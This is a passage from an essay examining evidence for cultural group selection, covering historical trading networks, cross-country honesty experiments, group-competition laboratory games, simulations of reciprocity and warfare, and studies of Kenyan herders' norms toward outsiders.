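It is also unclear how different the two groups were. In 2012 Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the letters and argued that the Maghribis, too, used courts and formal contracts and worked with outsiders. In their view, the incidents Greif cited do not show a whole community boycotting a cheat. Greif replied that many of their legal cases had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that courts did little to control agents abroad.

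The dispute over the letters is about how merchants enforced honesty. Whoever is right, nobody knows how often agents cheated in either network, so comparing the networks' success cannot show whether the more honest group did better.

Genoa's history suggests another way such institutions change. Greif wrote in a 2006 book that personal reputation had long regulated Genoese trade too. As the traders grew wealthier, keeping track of everyone's conduct took up too much of their time, and they eventually adopted a legal system based on Roman law, which the Church had preserved. Like the fishermen of Alanya, they changed their rules because the old ones had become inconvenient, and they had grown wealthier before they did so.

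### The Sukuma, and honesty across countries

The Sukuma of Tanzania come closer to passing the test, since they were far more generous in ultimatum games than their Pimbwe neighbours. They are also better at organising public goods and have an elaborate system of village government, which the Pimbwe lack. A key part of this system is Sungusungu, a form of village justice that spread in the early 1980s in response to cattle theft.

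The Sukuma, the more generous and better organised people, are the ones expanding, as cultural group selection would predict. But Sukuma herders had been moving south in search of pasture well before the researchers ran the games, and before Sungusungu existed. Families who take valuable cattle to live among strangers have good reason to help one another, so expansion may have made the Sukuma more cooperative. Researchers could test this by running the same games with Sukuma who never left their homeland. If they were just as generous, the generosity probably came first. Even then, this would be a single comparison between two peoples, one of which had large herds.

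The best-known comparison of honesty across societies is an experiment that Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz published in 2016, with 2,568 young people in 23 countries. Each participant rolled a die twice in private and reported the first roll. Reports of one to five earned that many units of money, and a six earned nothing. Nobody could identify individual liars, but the average amount claimed showed how much lying there was. That average would be 2.5 if everyone were honest, about 3.5 if everyone bent the rules by reporting the better-paying of their two rolls, and 5 if everyone lied as much as possible.

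Reports were higher in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, though the average in every country was far below 5. Many participants seem to have preferred a small lie they could partly justify to an outright one.

Gächter and Schulz measured rule-breaking in each country in 2003, when most participants were still children and could hardly have contributed to it. They therefore suggested that growing up among widespread rule-breaking makes people less honest. But the participants' parents could have contributed to the rule-breaking and also taught their children to cheat. An older tradition of dishonesty would then explain both the rule-breaking and the lies about dice.

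Neither explanation shows that honest countries outcompete dishonest ones. A 2016 study by David Hugh-Jones addresses that question more directly. He tested the honesty of about 1,500 people in 15 countries and found that people in richer countries were more honest on average. But the link came from differences in wealth that already existed in 1950, and countries with more honest citizens had not grown noticeably faster since then. This could be because prosperity makes people honest, or because honesty helped countries grow only at an earlier stage. The result is hard to reconcile with a steady advantage from honesty, although the sample of countries is small and honesty today may not reflect honesty in 1950.

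### Winners that were unequal, deceptive or brutal

Many groups have also succeeded while treating people very badly. Rome conquered the Mediterranean while slaves made up perhaps a fifth of Italy's population. The West African kingdom of Dahomey conquered the coastal states of Allada and Whydah in the 1720s and sold captives to European slave traders. In the eighteenth century, the Comanche controlled the southern Great Plains, raided deep into Mexico and kept captives as slaves.

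Deception has also succeeded. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting at Cajamarca and seized him in an ambush. Pizarro accepted an enormous ransom in gold and silver, then had Atahualpa killed.

Like the cases of honest or generous winners, these cases don't separate the effect of a group's morals from its other advantages. Pizarro, for example, had steel and horses, and he arrived just after a civil war. But they rule out the strong claim that competition reliably eliminates groups with harsh or dishonest practices. At most, fairness might slightly improve a group's chances, and many brutal groups could still win.

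Defenders of the theory can reply that conquerors are often fair to one another. The Mongols killed on an enormous scale, but before a battle with the Tatars in 1202, Genghis Khan forbade his men to stop for plunder and promised to share it out after the victory. When some of his relatives disobeyed, he confiscated what they had taken. This rule plausibly helped the Mongols win, because warriors who trust that the spoils will be divided fairly can concentrate on fighting.

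The reply works less well for people who suffer inside the society. Spartan citizens called one another equals and ate at common tables, but they also ruled a much larger population of helots, whom they forced to farm the land. Each year Spartan officials formally declared war on the helots so that killing one would not count as murder. Sparta was fairly equal if only citizens belonged to the group, but one of the most unequal societies known if the helots belonged to it too. A theorist who leaves out everyone a winning group mistreated will always find that winners treated their members fairly, so theorists have to decide who belongs to a group before looking at which groups won.

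The conclusion also depends on the period studied. Sparta, helped by Persian money, defeated democratic Athens in 404 BCE. By 371 BCE it had so few citizens that a defeat by Thebes crippled it, and the Thebans soon freed the helots of Messenia, on whose labour the Spartans depended. A historian who stopped in 404 would count Sparta as a success for harsh rule, but might count it as a failure after following it for another 35 years.

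The slaveholding states lost the American Civil War, but the Union also had about 22 million people to the Confederacy's 9 million, and most of the industry. Slavery may still have weakened the Confederacy by turning enslaved workers against it. About 180,000 Black men, many of whom had escaped from slavery, served in the Union army. A state that oppresses a large part of its population can drive those people to fight for its enemy, so fairness has some military value. How much it helps in a typical war is unknown.

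Recent archaeology suggests that fairer and harsher governments have both lasted. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) compared how 31 past societies were governed, some of them at more than one period. In these societies, rule by one person or a small clique went together with high inequality, spectacular ritual, officials who owed their posts to personal ties, and revenue from outside sources. A ruler who can live off plunder or control of trade needs his subjects' goodwill less than one who depends on their taxes.

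Feinman and colleagues also stress that shared government has been varied and persistent, which undermines the assumption that early states were naturally despotic. But its persistence does not show that it outcompeted despotic government, which also persisted.

Supporters of cultural group selection can accept all of this. In his 2025 book *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin argues that competition between societies produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improve people's welfare. If so, knowing that groups competed is not enough to tell whether their members came to treat one another better.

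### Cohesion without fairness

The historical record offers stronger evidence that groups gain an advantage from cohesion, the ability to stay and act together, than from fairness or honesty. The Nuer defeated the Dinka because they could assemble more men, and the Turkana punished cowards with beatings to keep raiding parties together. Neither case requires the group to be fair or honest in general. People may act together because they trust one another, but also because they fear punishment, share an enemy or expect plunder.

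Fairness can even make it harder for a group to act together. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could block the decisions of the whole parliament. This protected the equality of the nobles, but it also made it hard to raise taxes and soldiers. Russia, Prussia and Austria, whose monarchs had far more power, divided the country among themselves between 1772 and 1795. The Commonwealth's fairness was limited to its nobles, and most of its peasants were serfs.

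Democracies provide the closest thing to a proper test of whether fairness helps in war, because researchers can classify a government before a war begins and control for the size and strength of its army. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam did this in 2002 for wars since 1816 and found that democracies were more likely to win. Their main explanations were that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully, because voters punish those who lose, and that soldiers from democracies fight better, perhaps because they regard the war as legitimate.

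Only the second reason makes fairness a military strength, because choosing weak opponents has little to do with how citizens treat one another. The advantage of democracies also depends on how the wars are classified. In 2009 Alexander Downes reanalysed the data, including wars that ended in a draw and treating countries that joined a war later as a separate category, and found that the advantage was no longer statistically reliable.

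## Experiments on competition between human groups

In an experiment, researchers can assign people to groups at random, give every group the same resources and change only whether the groups compete. Advantages such as better weapons or a deeper harbour then cannot explain a difference in behaviour. But competition can change behaviour in two ways, and only the second is cultural group selection. First, people may contribute more because competition gives them a new reason to. Second, groups that already contribute more may outlast the others or attract their members, so the norm of contributing spreads even though nobody has a new reason to follow it.

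### Moving to a community that punishes

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose between a community with punishment and one without. They played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, every player picked a community, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to that community's common project. The experimenters multiplied the total contributions to each project by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the community's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the community with punishment, players could use these to reward or punish one another, and each token used either added one token to another member's earnings or took three away. At the end of the round, players saw what everyone in both communities had contributed and earned.

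In the first round, only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions, where they earned an average of 39 tokens, compared with 44 in the community without them. By the last round, 93% chose the community with sanctions. They contributed 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while players in the other community earned 42. The study's abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes, describes the community without sanctions as "fully depopulated", but 7% of players still chose it in the last round.

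Sanctions became profitable because players eventually had little need to use them. Without punishment, average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Actual earnings fell short of this by nearly 9 tokens per player in the first round but only about 0.2 in the last. As in the 2003 simulation by Boyd and colleagues, punishment is a small burden once almost everybody complies.

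Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. (Researchers have since run similar games with language models.)

| | Chose sanctions in first round | Chose sanctions in last round | Last-round earnings with sanctions | Last-round earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
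| Original study | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |

The original result replicated by every criterion in five of the seven cities. In Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning community did not earn reliably more than the other community. By the calculation above, sanctions in those two cities were still destroying five or six tokens per player in the last round, compared with two or fewer in the other five. The initial reluctance to join a community with punishment did not reappear in any city.

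Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to cultural group selection, because one community empties as people leave for a more successful one. It also shows that enforcement can work when most people leave it to others. In the replications, only 16% to 30% of the high contributors punished anyone for contributing little. But the experimenters gave the players the power to punish, so the players did not have to invent it or persuade others to accept it. The sanctioning community also competed only against a community with no enforcement. It might have done worse against one with courts, or one that could expel cheats.

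The result may also depend on whom people punish. A community that punished its generous members as heavily as its stingy ones, as players in Athens and Muscat did, would have little to attract newcomers. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against extending their finding to places with different cultural traditions, although they cite a comparable experiment in Turkey that had a similar result.

### Rivalry and the price of contributing

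In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) had 192 students in Finland play ten rounds of a public goods game in which groups competed directly and ten rounds without competition. Half the sessions began with the competitive rounds. The computer reshuffled the groups of four after every round, so players could not reward or punish each other for earlier choices. Each player had 20 tokens. The experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed and split it equally, so a player got back half of each token she gave.

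In the version with rivalry, they then paired the groups and compared total earnings. The richer group received twice the difference, and the poorer group lost the same amount. A contributed token adds one to the group's total, so it improves the group's result in the contest by two tokens, or half a token per member. That makes up exactly for the contributor's loss:

net cost of contributing a token = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0

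When groups competed, a student who contributed a token still earned less than a free rider in her own group, but no longer less than if she had kept the token. Average earnings over ten rounds rose from 251 tokens to 333, which means that contributions rose from about 5 tokens a round to about 13. On a 100-point scale, students also reported 14 points more anger at free riders and 5 points more guilt about earning more than their group-mates.

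Since the same people played both versions, in both orders, rivalry almost certainly caused the increase. It did so by making contributions free. No group disappeared, and nobody could join or copy a more successful one, so the students were responding to incentives. Incentives do not explain the anger as well, because getting angry could not help anonymous players who would never play together again. But students reported their feelings only after playing both versions, when they could easily compare the two and guess what the experimenters expected.

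Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, went further and eliminated low-earning groups. Their 168 students in Valencia played two blocks of ten rounds in groups of four, again getting back half of what they gave. In one version, the lowest-earning third of groups in the first block had to sit out the second and received only their basic allowance. In another, players only learned whether their group ranked in the top two thirds. In a third, the lowest-earning individuals had to drop out, regardless of their group. Students knew from the start which rule applied.

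| | Share contributed, first block | Share contributed, second block |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 35% | 25% |
| Ranking of groups only | 42% | 35% |
| Elimination of individuals | 36% | 23% |
| Elimination of groups | 92% | 62% |

A threat to individuals did not help, because contributors earn less than the free riders in their group and so are more likely to drop out. A threat to whole groups gave everyone a stake in the group's total. Members of a surviving group that kept cooperating fully could earn twice the basic allowance.

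Eckel and colleagues describe this as group-level selection, but contributions were already at 92% in the first block, before anyone had been eliminated. The second block is a better test of selection because only the higher-earning groups took part and they faced no further threat. If those groups had acquired a lasting norm, they should have kept contributing. Instead, their contributions fell from 85% at the start of the block to 28% at the end, when they no longer differed reliably from those of the other groups. Ten rounds may be too few for a norm to become established, but one would expect this decline if competition between groups sustains a costly practice only while the competition lasts.

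### Competition between firms

Firms expose people to competition for years, rather than the hour of a laboratory experiment. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, examined whether workers in more competitive markets are more likely to say that most people can be trusted. They chose this survey question because earlier experiments had linked people's answers to their own trustworthiness and to what they expect of others, but it does not measure how people behave at work.

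The researchers first compared 614 American workers surveyed in 2004, measuring competition by the share of an industry's sales that went to firms outside the largest 50. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the proportion of workers who trusted others was 1.9 points higher. The share was 87% for used-car dealers and 1.2% for makers of chocolate from cacao beans, so the estimate implies that the proportion who trust others is about 16 points higher among people who sell used cars than among people who make chocolate. The researchers found no link among people new to the labour market and a stronger one among those who had probably worked longer, which suggests that the result is not simply due to trusting people preferring competitive industries. They still considered this comparison their weakest evidence of cause.

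A change in banking law provided a better test. From the 1970s, American states lifted their limits on where banks could open branches, at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms both opened and closed. In 17,455 survey answers from 41 states, trust showed no upward trend before the change and began to rise about four years after it. The estimated effect was an extra 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points a year, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for.

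The same reforms raised incomes, which might have increased trust by itself. Francois and colleagues therefore looked at states with large oil reserves, where rising oil prices had also raised incomes, and found no increase in trust. This makes income a less likely explanation, though banking reform could have affected people in other ways.

To follow individuals, the researchers used a German survey in which the same people answered the trust question in 2003, 2008 and 2013. The sample included 6,447 workers, and about a quarter of the observations involved a change of industry. Someone who moved from an industry with five equally large firms to one with ten became about 4.5 percentage points more likely to trust others. Workers who moved to more competitive industries had not already been growing more trusting, and their incomes did not rise faster than other people's. However, they chose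 to move, so something else about the new job may have made them more trusting.

Francois and colleagues tested 220 people, mostly students, in a Paris laboratory. In each round, two players received €10 each and could contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters increased by half and shared equally. A player lost 25 cents on every euro she gave. In the competitive version, a pair received its share only if its pot was at least as large as a rival pair's. Partners and rivals changed every round. Without competition, the median contribution began at about €2 and fell below €1. With competition, it began just under €5 and soon settled above €6.

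Here, too, competition changed what was in a player's interest. If everyone else gives the full €10, a player who also gives €10 receives €15. A player who gives €9 leaves her pair behind its rivals, so she loses her share of the pot and keeps only €1. Matching the others is therefore the selfish choice, whatever amount they give.

After the game, about half of the players in the ordinary version said that people can be trusted. The share was 14.6 percentage points higher in the competitive version, after adjusting for age, sex, education and marital status. Without these adjustments, the difference falls to 12.2 points and is no longer statistically significant. Having generous rivals raised a player's later contributions about as much as having generous partners did, even though it made the player more likely to lose. This suggests that players were learning what other people are like,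 not just feeling grateful for their winnings.

The four results fit cultural group selection, but other processes could also explain them. In UBC's *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers*, Francois argues that employers who cannot get their staff to cooperate are likely to be driven out by those who can, which would be selection. But workers who fear for their jobs may also start to help one another without any firm closing. More firms closed in the states that deregulated their banks, but the researchers did not check whether those firms had less cooperative staff. The German workers may have learned the norms of their new workplaces, as migrants do in Boyd and Richerson's models, but that would not explain how the workplaces acquired those norms. In the laboratory, no group died out and nobody could copy a winning pair's habits, so the incentives are enough to explain the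 contributions.

### Why neither repeated dealings nor rivalry is enough

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated selection to investigate why people cooperate with someone they will deal with only once, and then compared the results with how people behave. One explanation is that our ancestors nearly always met their partners again, so people still treat a stranger from their own group as if they were starting a long relationship. The other is that groups of cooperators defeated groups of selfish people. The simulations tested each explanation alone and then both together.

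Two players start with one unit each. The first gives any part of their unit to the second, who receives double the amount. The second then does the same in return. If both give everything, each ends with 2 units instead of 1. In the repeated version, the pair plays 100 times, each starting with a new unit every time, and every gift after the first depends on the partner's last gift.

An escalator gives back more than she received until both players are giving everything, while a de-escalator gives back less until both are giving nothing. Efferson and colleagues also allowed what they call ambiguous reciprocity, where a player gives back more than she received if the gift was small and less if it was large. Two ambiguous players settle on giving an intermediate amount.

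Escalators usually spread at first. Once they are common, everyone gives everything, so how an escalator would treat a less generous partner no longer matters. Suppose two escalators both answer a full gift with a full gift, but one would answer a gift of nothing with 0.6 and the other with 0.4, with their replies rising linearly in between. When their partners all give everything, the two behave identically, so chance determines which becomes more common.

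The difference matters when a player starts to hold back. If he gives 0.8 instead of 1, he saves 0.2. The more forgiving escalator then reduces her own gift by 0.08, which costs him 0.16 after doubling, so he gains 0.04 overall. The stricter one reduces hers by 0.12, which costs him 0.24, so he loses 0.04 compared with giving everything. In general, a player gains by holding back if the partner's gift falls by less than half of the amount withheld.

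A small chance shift towards forgiving escalators therefore lets ambiguous players spread, because they hold back when partners are generous and still do tolerably well with each other. But ambiguous players are also too forgiving. If one gives 0.3 in reply to nothing and 0.7 in reply to a full gift, her reply falls by only 0.4 for each unit withheld, so her partner does best by giving nothing. De-escalators then take over, and cooperation collapses.

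Cooperation often lasted when the researchers ruled out ambiguous strategies, but not when they allowed them, even with 1,000 rounds or with gifts that quadrupled. If few people behave ambiguously, that is consistent with the simulations, in which de-escalators soon replace those who do. The ambiguous strategy is also simple, since it requires remembering only the partner's last gift.

Competition between groups failed for different reasons. These simulations had 40 groups of 24 players, who met each partner only once. Neighbouring groups sometimes competed, and the group with more resources was more likely to win and replace the other with a daughter group.

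Groups quickly became alike because either a third or two thirds of each group's members moved in every generation. Only about 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies was between groups. If a gift doubles in value, the condition F_ST > c/b would require more than 50%.

Even where groups differed, cooperative groups that stayed in place often lost their advantage because they were competing with their own daughter groups, the problem Akdeniz and van Veelen had identified. Migration could also stop cooperation from helping a group win. If people moved after sharing food or skills but before the next contest, they took their strength with them, perhaps to the group's opponents.

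Competition alone produced cooperation only when migration was at the lower level, the gains stayed in the group until the contest, and the outcome depended on resources as strongly as the model allowed. Efferson and colleagues point out that counting ancient wars therefore reveals little about whether competition produced cooperation. A researcher would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

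### How the two work together

When the simulations combined repeated dealings with competition between groups, cooperation often evolved where neither produced it alone. The level of cooperation was far higher than the sum of the two separate effects. Cooperation could evolve from an entirely selfish population, even when two thirds of each group migrated and the groups themselves never moved.

Among players who meet only once, competition between groups has to make up for a sacrifice every time somebody gives. Among escalators, who deal with each other repeatedly, giving is already worthwhile, and the danger is that slow drift lets ambiguous players in. A group where this has begun produces less than its neighbours and is more likely to lose to them. Competition can therefore stop the decay without large differences between groups, and the 4% to 7% in the simulations was enough. This is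 equilibrium selection again, with repeated dealings taking the place of punishment.

The result weakens a common argument against group selection, that reciprocity explains cooperation more simply. It also weakens the claim that warfare between groups is enough to sustain cooperation. But the failure of reciprocity depends partly on what the models leave out. Simulated players cannot choose their partners, leave a bad one, or learn how a partner has treated others. They also cannot agree on rules, as the fishermen of Alanya did. Any of these abilities might protect cooperators without a rival group.

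Strategies in the simulations pass to the next generation with random mutations, as genes do, so the simulations are not specifically about culture either. Efferson and colleagues did not simulate cultural learning or norms backed by punishment, but they expect that cultural learning would help by keeping groups more distinct, and they note that such norms can also make cooperation self-sustaining.

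### The Ngenika and the Perepka

The simulations predict different behaviour in a game played only once, depending on what shaped people. If it was repeated dealings alone or competition between groups alone, people should usually begin with a small gift and de-escalate, whoever the partner is. If it was both, they should begin generously and escalate with members of their own group, but begin cautiously and de-escalate with outsiders.

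Efferson and colleagues tested this with two farming peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. They live about 30 kilometres apart and know of each other, but nobody remembered any hostility between them. State institutions have little reach there, so courts and contracts were unlikely to influence the results. One of the researchers, Helen Bernhard, had lived in the area for 15 years and spoke the local language.

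Each of two players received 5 kina, about half of a good day's wage for casual work. The first could send the second any whole number of kina, which the experimenter doubled. Before learning the amount sent, the second player said how much she would return for each possible gift, and the experimenter also doubled the amount returned. Players knew which group their partner belonged to but not who the partner was. Roughly 70 pairs played, some within the same group and some across groups.

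When the partner came from the player's own group, the odds of sending a larger first gift were about six times as high, and the odds of a second player returning more were nearly five times as high. Players escalated with members of their own group and de-escalated with outsiders, the pattern that evolved when repeated dealings and competition operated together.

Because the researchers assigned the type of partner, the experiment shows that a partner's group affected how people played. It doesn't explain how they came to play that way, since the researchers did not vary how often the players' ancestors dealt with one another or fought. Players may have followed a custom they learned as children, or expected their own people to be more generous in return. The match also covers only two peoples in one region. It is stronger evidence against theories that predict de-escalation with everyone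 than for any particular history of how the pattern arose.

### What rivalry destroys

Stronger cooperation inside groups can leave people poorer overall. Suppose two villages of 50 people each persuade every member to spend a day building a palisade. Both villages are now more cooperative, but neither has gained an advantage over the other, and together they have lost 100 days of work. If they fight anyway, they also lose lives and crops.

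The experiments with rivalry mostly excluded such losses. In Puurtinen and Mappes's game, the contest moved tokens from one group to the other without destroying any, and contributions created new tokens, so more cooperation always raised total earnings. Puurtinen and Mappes acknowledge that real groups can also gain together through trade or ruin each other in war, and that competition does not inevitably make a society more productive.

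Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, tested whether groups could benefit from rivalry without conflict. Their 216 students in Erfurt, Germany, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of three or four and had 12 tokens each per round. Some saw only their own group's average contribution after each round. Others also saw the average of another group, whose results had no effect on their earnings.

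Contributions rose by about 40% when players could see the other group. The average rose from 4.0 tokens to 5.5 in groups of three, and from 2.7 to 4.1 in groups of four. Since neither group could take anything from the other, players kept the whole gain. Each player earned about 1.7 units more per round in the groups of three and 0.8 more in the groups of four.

Students gave more after seeing their group fall behind and cut back by a smaller amount when it was ahead. They still resented free riders in their own group. In groups of four that could see another group, contributions still fell from 5.0 tokens in the first ten rounds to 3.2 in the last ten. Contributions held steady in groups of three, where a contributor got back more of each token.

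The ranking in Eckel and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had no reliable effect. Their students knew they would learn only after ten rounds whether their group was in the top two thirds or the bottom third. The students in Erfurt saw after every round how far ahead or behind they were, while they could still respond. That may explain the different results, though neither experiment varied how often groups could compare themselves.

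## Which norms group competition favours and whom they protect

The farmers in Papua New Guinea who were generous to their own people and wary of outsiders behaved much as competition between groups would lead one to expect. The condition F_ST > c/b treats every benefit as staying inside the group. Suppose instead that a person who keeps a norm provides b_in to members of her own group and b_out to outsiders, spread evenly over all the other groups. With G groups of equal size, the condition becomes

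F_ST > c / [b_in − b_out/(G − 1)]

If there are many groups, the last term almost vanishes, because help spread across hundreds of groups benefits them all about equally and gives none an advantage. If there are few groups, helping outsiders makes it harder for the norm to spread, because it strengthens the group's rivals. A norm that costs 1 and brings 5 to members and 2 to outsiders needs an F_ST of 0.20 to spread among 50 groups, but 0.33 if there are only two. By the same formula, a norm of harming outsiders has a negative b_out and spreads more easily, especially when there are only two groups.

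Outsiders count in a norm's favour only if they respond to it. Let R be the value to the group of what they do in return, whether they bring trade, send help or call off a raid. With many groups,

F_ST > c / (b_in + R)

(If the return goes to the person who kept the norm and not to her group, it reduces c instead.)

The table applies this to some examples. If F_ST is 0.1, the benefit to the group has to be more than ten times the cost.

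| What the person does | c | b_in | R | F_ST needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scout tells his clan about fresh grazing he could have kept for his own animals | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0.083 |
| A grain seller gives foreign buyers full measure, and they keep coming to her village's market | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0.067 |
| The same, but buyers notice only half of all short measures | 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.133 |
| A warrior spares a camp too weak to fight back and too poor to trade | 1 | 0 | 0 | No value is enough |

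The scout's honesty makes the clan work better, so competition between clans favours it. The seller's honesty wins partners for her village, but competition favours it only while buyers are likely enough to discover cheating. The warrior's restraint only makes him poorer. If half of all warriors keep such a rule and the baseline payoff is 10, their share falls to 47.4% in the next generation, however they are grouped. A group of only restrained warriors does worse than its neighbours. If raiders share their loot, restraint also leaves the rest of the group poorer, so b_in is negative.

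A value held as a constraint applies in all these cases. The used-car dealer who never conceals a fault is honest with her neighbours, with customers who would find out and with customers who never could. Group competition can support honesty towards the first two groups, but it works against honesty towards the third. A rule that allowed undiscoverable lies would therefore do better in group competition than her absolute rule, provided people could tell which lies were undiscoverable. This is hard to judge. If a lie gains 1 and its discovery loses 15, lying brings a net gain on average only when the chance of discovery is below about 7%. People who often misjudge such small chances may do better with a rule against all lies.

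### Whom Kenyan herders think they should help

If competition between groups shapes norms, people should feel more obliged to help those who share their culture than those who do not. Handley and Mathew tested this among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples of northern Kenya who compete for pasture and water and often raid one another's livestock.

Researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about how to behave. Ten concerned cooperation, nine crime and punishment, nine raiding and ten family life. The other 11 were customs that the researchers thought might mark group membership. F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, was 0.002 to 0.058 for pairs of clans within a people and for pairs of Turkana territories. Between peoples it was 0.087 to 0.215, so for group competition to favour a norm there, its benefit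 to the group would need to be roughly 5 to 11 times its cost.

Participants also heard 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and said whether what the person did was right. For some participants the stranger always came from the same clan, for others from another clan of the same people, and for others from a different people. Support for cooperation fell steeply with cultural distance. In the researchers' statistical model, a rise in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a participant would approve of the cooperative act.

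Differences in raiding norms best predicted this decline. Differences in group markers had a smaller effect, and the other three kinds of norm had no reliable effect. Handley and Mathew take this as a sign that selection between groups acts most strongly on norms of warfare, since raids determine who gets scarce livestock. But they acknowledge that they could not have predicted this result, because nobody knew beforehand which norms matter most to a group's success.

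Geographic distance is a serious confound in the study, because peoples who live further apart also differ more in culture (the correlation between distance and F_ST was 0.93). Herders may help their own people because they are more likely to meet them again or hear about them from friends. Handley and Mathew reply that distance had no significant effect after controlling for F_ST, but this is weak evidence because a regression can hardly separate two variables that are so closely correlated. Their better argument is that differences in raiding norms, the strongest predictor, were less correlated with distance (0.63).

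Everyone who heard about a stranger from "a different people" was assigned the same F_ST value, the average over all six pairs of peoples. The study therefore shows that herders favour their own people over others, but not that they favour a similar foreign people over a dissimilar one.

In the one exception to this procedure, some Rendille heard stories about a stranger who was specifically a Samburu. Contrary to the prediction, they approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although other Rendille are culturally much closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the friendship of the more numerous Samburu, so R, as used above, is large for them. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out this policy by discussion, which would not require selection between groups.

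The Borana were the most cooperative overall, particularly towards other peoples. Those in the study live where Islam has a strong influence and encourages giving more generally. Handley and Mathew suggest that selection may also act on larger groups, such as religions. This is possible, but the theory would be hard to disprove if researchers could always point to a larger group after finding unexpected generosity.

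Another awkward result is that people were most willing to help, and cultural distance mattered least, in the stories about sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man on his way to hospital. Neither stranger could easily repay the help. Participants were least willing to trust a stranger to sell their cow in town and bring back the money. Handley and Mathew attribute the exceptions to empathy, or to norms that came with state services such as food aid and hospitals. However, as in an opinion poll, participants didn't have to give anything up when they answered.

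### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

Competition could also favour open hostility. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, modelled how generosity within a group and hostility towards outsiders might evolve together, even though each on its own is a disadvantage. Their simulated people are either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. That makes four types:

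| | Gives to the group | Trades peacefully with outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |

The model has 20 groups of 26 adults each. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02, which the whole group shares. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person on the other side, or 0.026 if everyone there is tolerant. Tolerant non-altruists therefore do best within a group.

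Each generation, every group meets another. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other are tolerant, the chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%. The probability that a hostile meeting turns into war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, the remaining losers die at a rate of 2.5 times the difference in shares, so with a lead of 20 percentage points, half of them die. The winners' children then settle the empty places.

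The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists and about 15% were parochial, and most meetings between groups were friendly. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85%, and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Wars in the warlike state killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate estimated for early human societies. The population could shift from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and could also shift back.

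Parochial altruists, who help their own group and are hostile to outsiders, spread even though each would have had more children by switching to another type, after accounting for the greater risk that the switch would lead to the group's defeat. They spread because evenly matched groups avoid war. When their group does fight, its opponent usually has fewer parochial altruists, so the land it wins goes to parochial altruists.

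Choi and Bowles's description of the two traits as genetic has attracted the most criticism. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible because it needs extra assumptions. A cultural version, in which people's attitudes change within a lifetime or over a few generations, is still open. Choi and Bowles acknowledged that there is no evidence that such genes exist, and that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

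Böhm and colleagues tested the cultural version in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured generosity by how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by how they divided it between a group member and an outsider. In one study, 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 could pay to benefit their own side and harm the other. More generous fans paid more, and so did more parochial fans, as the model assumes.

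But generous fans also tended to be less parochial, as did generous students in an earlier study. In 43% of the measurements across all five studies, people were generous and treated outsiders as well as they treated members, while in only 14% they were generous and showed mild favouritism. People in the studies were also more parochial towards some groups than others, whereas in the model a person is hostile to all outsiders or to none. The model can still describe what happens in a long war, but not how a typical generous person behaves in peacetime.

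Another difficulty is that fighters may not be making a sacrifice at all. According to *The evolution of peace* (Glowacki, 2024), raiders in small societies usually attack only one or two people, at little risk to themselves, and often gain status or goods. If raiding benefits the raider, explaining it doesn't require selection between groups.

People may also be less hostile by default than the model implies. The commentary *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are by default neutral rather than aggressive* (2024) points out that when experiments let people do nothing to outsiders, they generally prefer that to helping or attacking them. The inequality also predicts indifference toward outsiders who can neither repay nor retaliate, as long as there is nothing to gain by harming them, but weak outsiders who own something worth taking are in more danger.

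### How norms came to protect more people

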